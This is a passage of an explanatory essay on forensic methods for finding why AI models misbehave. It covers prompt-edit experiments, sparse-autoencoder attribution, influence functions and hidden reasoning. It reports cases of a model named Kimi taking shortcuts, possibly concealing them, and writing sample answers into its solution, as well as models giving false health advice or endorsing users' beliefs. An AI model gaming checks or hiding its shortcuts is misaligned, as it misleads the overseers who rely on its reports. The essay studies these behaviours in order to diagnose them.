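| Kimi thought it should leave the errors alone | Asked about the same situation in the third person, it will sometimes advise leaving them | It never did |
| Kimi knew that the user would object | After a shortcut, it will more often choose a narrow review that would miss it | It did not |

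The first two results support the explanation that Kimi was lazy, meaning only that it tends to choose whatever takes less work. The third is much harder to interpret, because Kimi might have known that the user would object and still not hidden what it did. It might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice of review, or been unwilling to hide it.

How much the missing cover-up counts depends on how likely the test was to reveal one. Suppose an investigator starts with even odds that Kimi knew, and that a model that did not know would never seem to hide anything. If the test catches a guilty model with probability q, then after it finds nothing:

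P(Kimi knew) = (1 − q) / (2 − q)

The probability falls from 50 to 9 per cent if q is 90 per cent, but only to 41 per cent if q is 30 per cent. Nobody knows q for this test. Estimating it would mean trying the test on models known to be hiding something, and *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests building such models for practice.

A second case involving Kimi shows that a positive result can also be ambiguous. Kimi was given sample questions to help it improve another model's maths, and it often wrote the answers into its solution. It stopped when it had to state after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The investigators attributed the behaviour to poor judgement. But a model that knew it was cheating might also stop once it had to report on itself, so this edit does not separate the two explanations as well as the shutdown edits did.

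Testing one cause at a time can also mislead, as it can when a model discriminates by both race and sex. In an earlier set of forensic case studies, Aditya and Gerson asked a related model, Kimi K2.5, to improve an email to investors. A file showed that the main client was using the company's product to watch an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model disclosed this or raised concerns in 65 per cent of runs. Removing the ethically troubling content reduced the figure to 35 per cent, and it fell to about 3 per cent only when they removed several other reasons as well. The reasons the model cited most often were not the ones with the largest effect.

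### From features to behaviour

Editing a prompt can show which words trigger a behaviour, but not why the model responds to them that way. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), working at OpenAI, looked for causes among the features of a sparse autoencoder. For prompts that a model sometimes answered well and sometimes badly, they calculated how much more each feature contributed to the bad answer than to the good one.

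The exact method would be to set one feature to its average level, run the model again and see how much less likely the bad reply became. With about 2 million features, that would take too long. They instead estimated the effect of every feature from a single calculation:

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's direction in the activations, a is the activation at one word of the prompt, and ā is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient g describes how the loss changes as the activation changes, and the loss rises as the reply becomes less likely. Suppose a feature is 3 units above its average, and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.2. Then δ is 0.6, so the reply would be about 55 per cent (e^−0.6) as likely without the feature. The estimate assumes that each unit has the same effect, and it can be badly wrong when that is not true.

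The method therefore needs a check. Dupre la Tour and Mossing took the 100 features with the largest differences, raised or lowered each one and graded the model's new replies. They did this for a model trained to give false health information, which had begun to misbehave in other ways too, and for one that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. The same feature, associated with words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable", ranked first in both cases. Raising it in well-behaved models increased the two kinds of bad reply by 53 and 40 per cent.

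This is better evidence than a label alone, and it differs in kind from the CHIVE test, where the predictors could read features but not change them. It shows that the feature can produce such replies, but not that it produced any particular one. The ranking averages over 35 pairs of replies in the first case and 148 in the second, so it gives the person who received the false health advice a global explanation.

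### Tracing an output to its training data

Influence functions look further back, to the examples a model learned from. They estimate how an output would change if someone removed one training example and trained the model again. This could matter to a writer who wants payment for the use of a book, or to a developer looking for the source of a dangerous answer. Retraining a large model once for every example is impossible, so the method estimates the result from the finished model:

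I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, z is the training example and z′ is the output in question. The gradient ∇L(z) shows the direction in which training on the example moves the model's settings, and ∇L(z′) shows how the loss on the output changes as the settings change. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the final settings, and so how strongly the rest of the data limits changes to them. Dividing I by the number of training examples estimates how much the loss on z′ would rise if z were removed.

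Suppose a model has a single setting and predicts the same delivery time for every parcel. It learned from ten parcels that took 50 hours on average, so it predicts 50. One of them took 80 hours, and we want to estimate how much it helped the model predict a new parcel that took 70. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradients are 50 − 80 = −30 for the training parcel and 50 − 70 = −20 for the new one, and H is 1. The influence is 600, which divided by ten gives an estimated rise in loss of 60 if the training parcel is removed. Actually removing it lowers the average to 46.7 and raises the loss on the new parcel from 200 to 272, a rise of 72. The estimate has the right sign but is too small, because it treats a complete removal as a tiny change.

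In a language model, H is far too large to calculate. A single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of H has a trillion entries. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three shortcuts. GradSim ignores H and measures only how similar the two gradients are. TrackStar replaces H with a table of how gradients vary together. K-FAC builds each layer's part of H from two much smaller tables, with 2 million entries in total for this layer. All three share a more basic problem, which is that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss. This seldom happens in a neural network.

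*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied a version of K-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters. It covered only the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, so its results concern how a response became possible, not why the finished assistant gave that response rather than another.

### How accurate are the estimates?

To test estimates of how training data influences a model's outputs, researchers usually train new models on random parts of the data and check whether the estimates rank the new models' outputs correctly. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the resulting score, which is 1 for a perfect match. *MAGIC* (2025) introduced a method that calculates influence exactly by following the whole training process, and reports near-perfect predictions. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) used this method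 on a small model learning arithmetic and got a score of 0.96, but only for one value of a technical constant in the training procedure. The calculation broke down when the constant was zero, and the model no longer learned arithmetic when the constant was larger. The method also needs the original order of the data and saved training states, so a company would have to keep these records from the start.

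Sindlinger and colleagues tested the three shortcuts more directly. They collected every sentence they could find that contained a certain grammatical pattern or supported a certain fact, then trained one model with those sentences and one with them removed. They kept the questions that only the first model got right, so the removed sentences must have mattered. Then they counted how many of the ten training sentences with the highest influence were among those removed.

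| What the model had learned | Share of the top ten, best method |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "there are all cars" | Up to 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words such as "anymore" | Up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | Up to 30% |
| Facts, such as the capital of Poland | Up to 35% |

For "himself" and "herself", an ordinary keyword search scored 100 per cent. Many of the other high-ranking sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn to write "himself". For facts, most of the top sentences in the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two names involved. Removing the supporting sentences lowered overall accuracy on the facts only slightly, from 18.8 to 15.1 per cent in one model and by a similar amount in the other. A model may therefore still produce a claim about a person after its developer has deleted the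 obvious sources.

These models were small, and larger ones may behave differently. Still, Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken estimates could lead to unfair payments or blame, and the results for facts support this warning.

Better approximations would not remove every disagreement between influence rankings. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a model simple enough for them to calculate influence exactly. The rankings still differed depending on whether they removed an example or gave it extra weight, and on whether they then let the model settle fully or took only one training step. Anyone who uses such a ranking to assign blame should therefore state which change it describes, and preferably make that change. Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* does this for a harmful behaviour that arose by itself in the model OLMo 2. It removes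 the 30,000 highest-ranked training items, or reverses their labels, and repeats the stage of training that used them.

### When the reasoning is no longer visible

Rajamanoharan and Nanda found the decisive edit by reading Gemini's reasoning, and the forensics protocol also begins with reading the model's reasoning. This may become harder, because the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that even a perfect detector that answered yes-or-no questions about a model could not replace written reasoning, because investigators use the reasoning to work out what to ask.

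Karvonen and colleagues are more optimistic about finding hypotheses. They described four odd behaviours to two older Claude models without telling them the causes, which an NLA had helped researchers find. The models named the right cause among their first three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time. CHIVE's main experiments also used models that wrote no reasoning before they answered, and the edits still worked.

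But most of these behaviours had fairly simple causes. In a run of a thousand actions, an investigator could change far more things, and several may matter only in combination. A wrong guess does little harm when an investigator can test every guess for a few dollars, but guessing is much less useful when the company has not kept the model or will allow only a handful of reruns.
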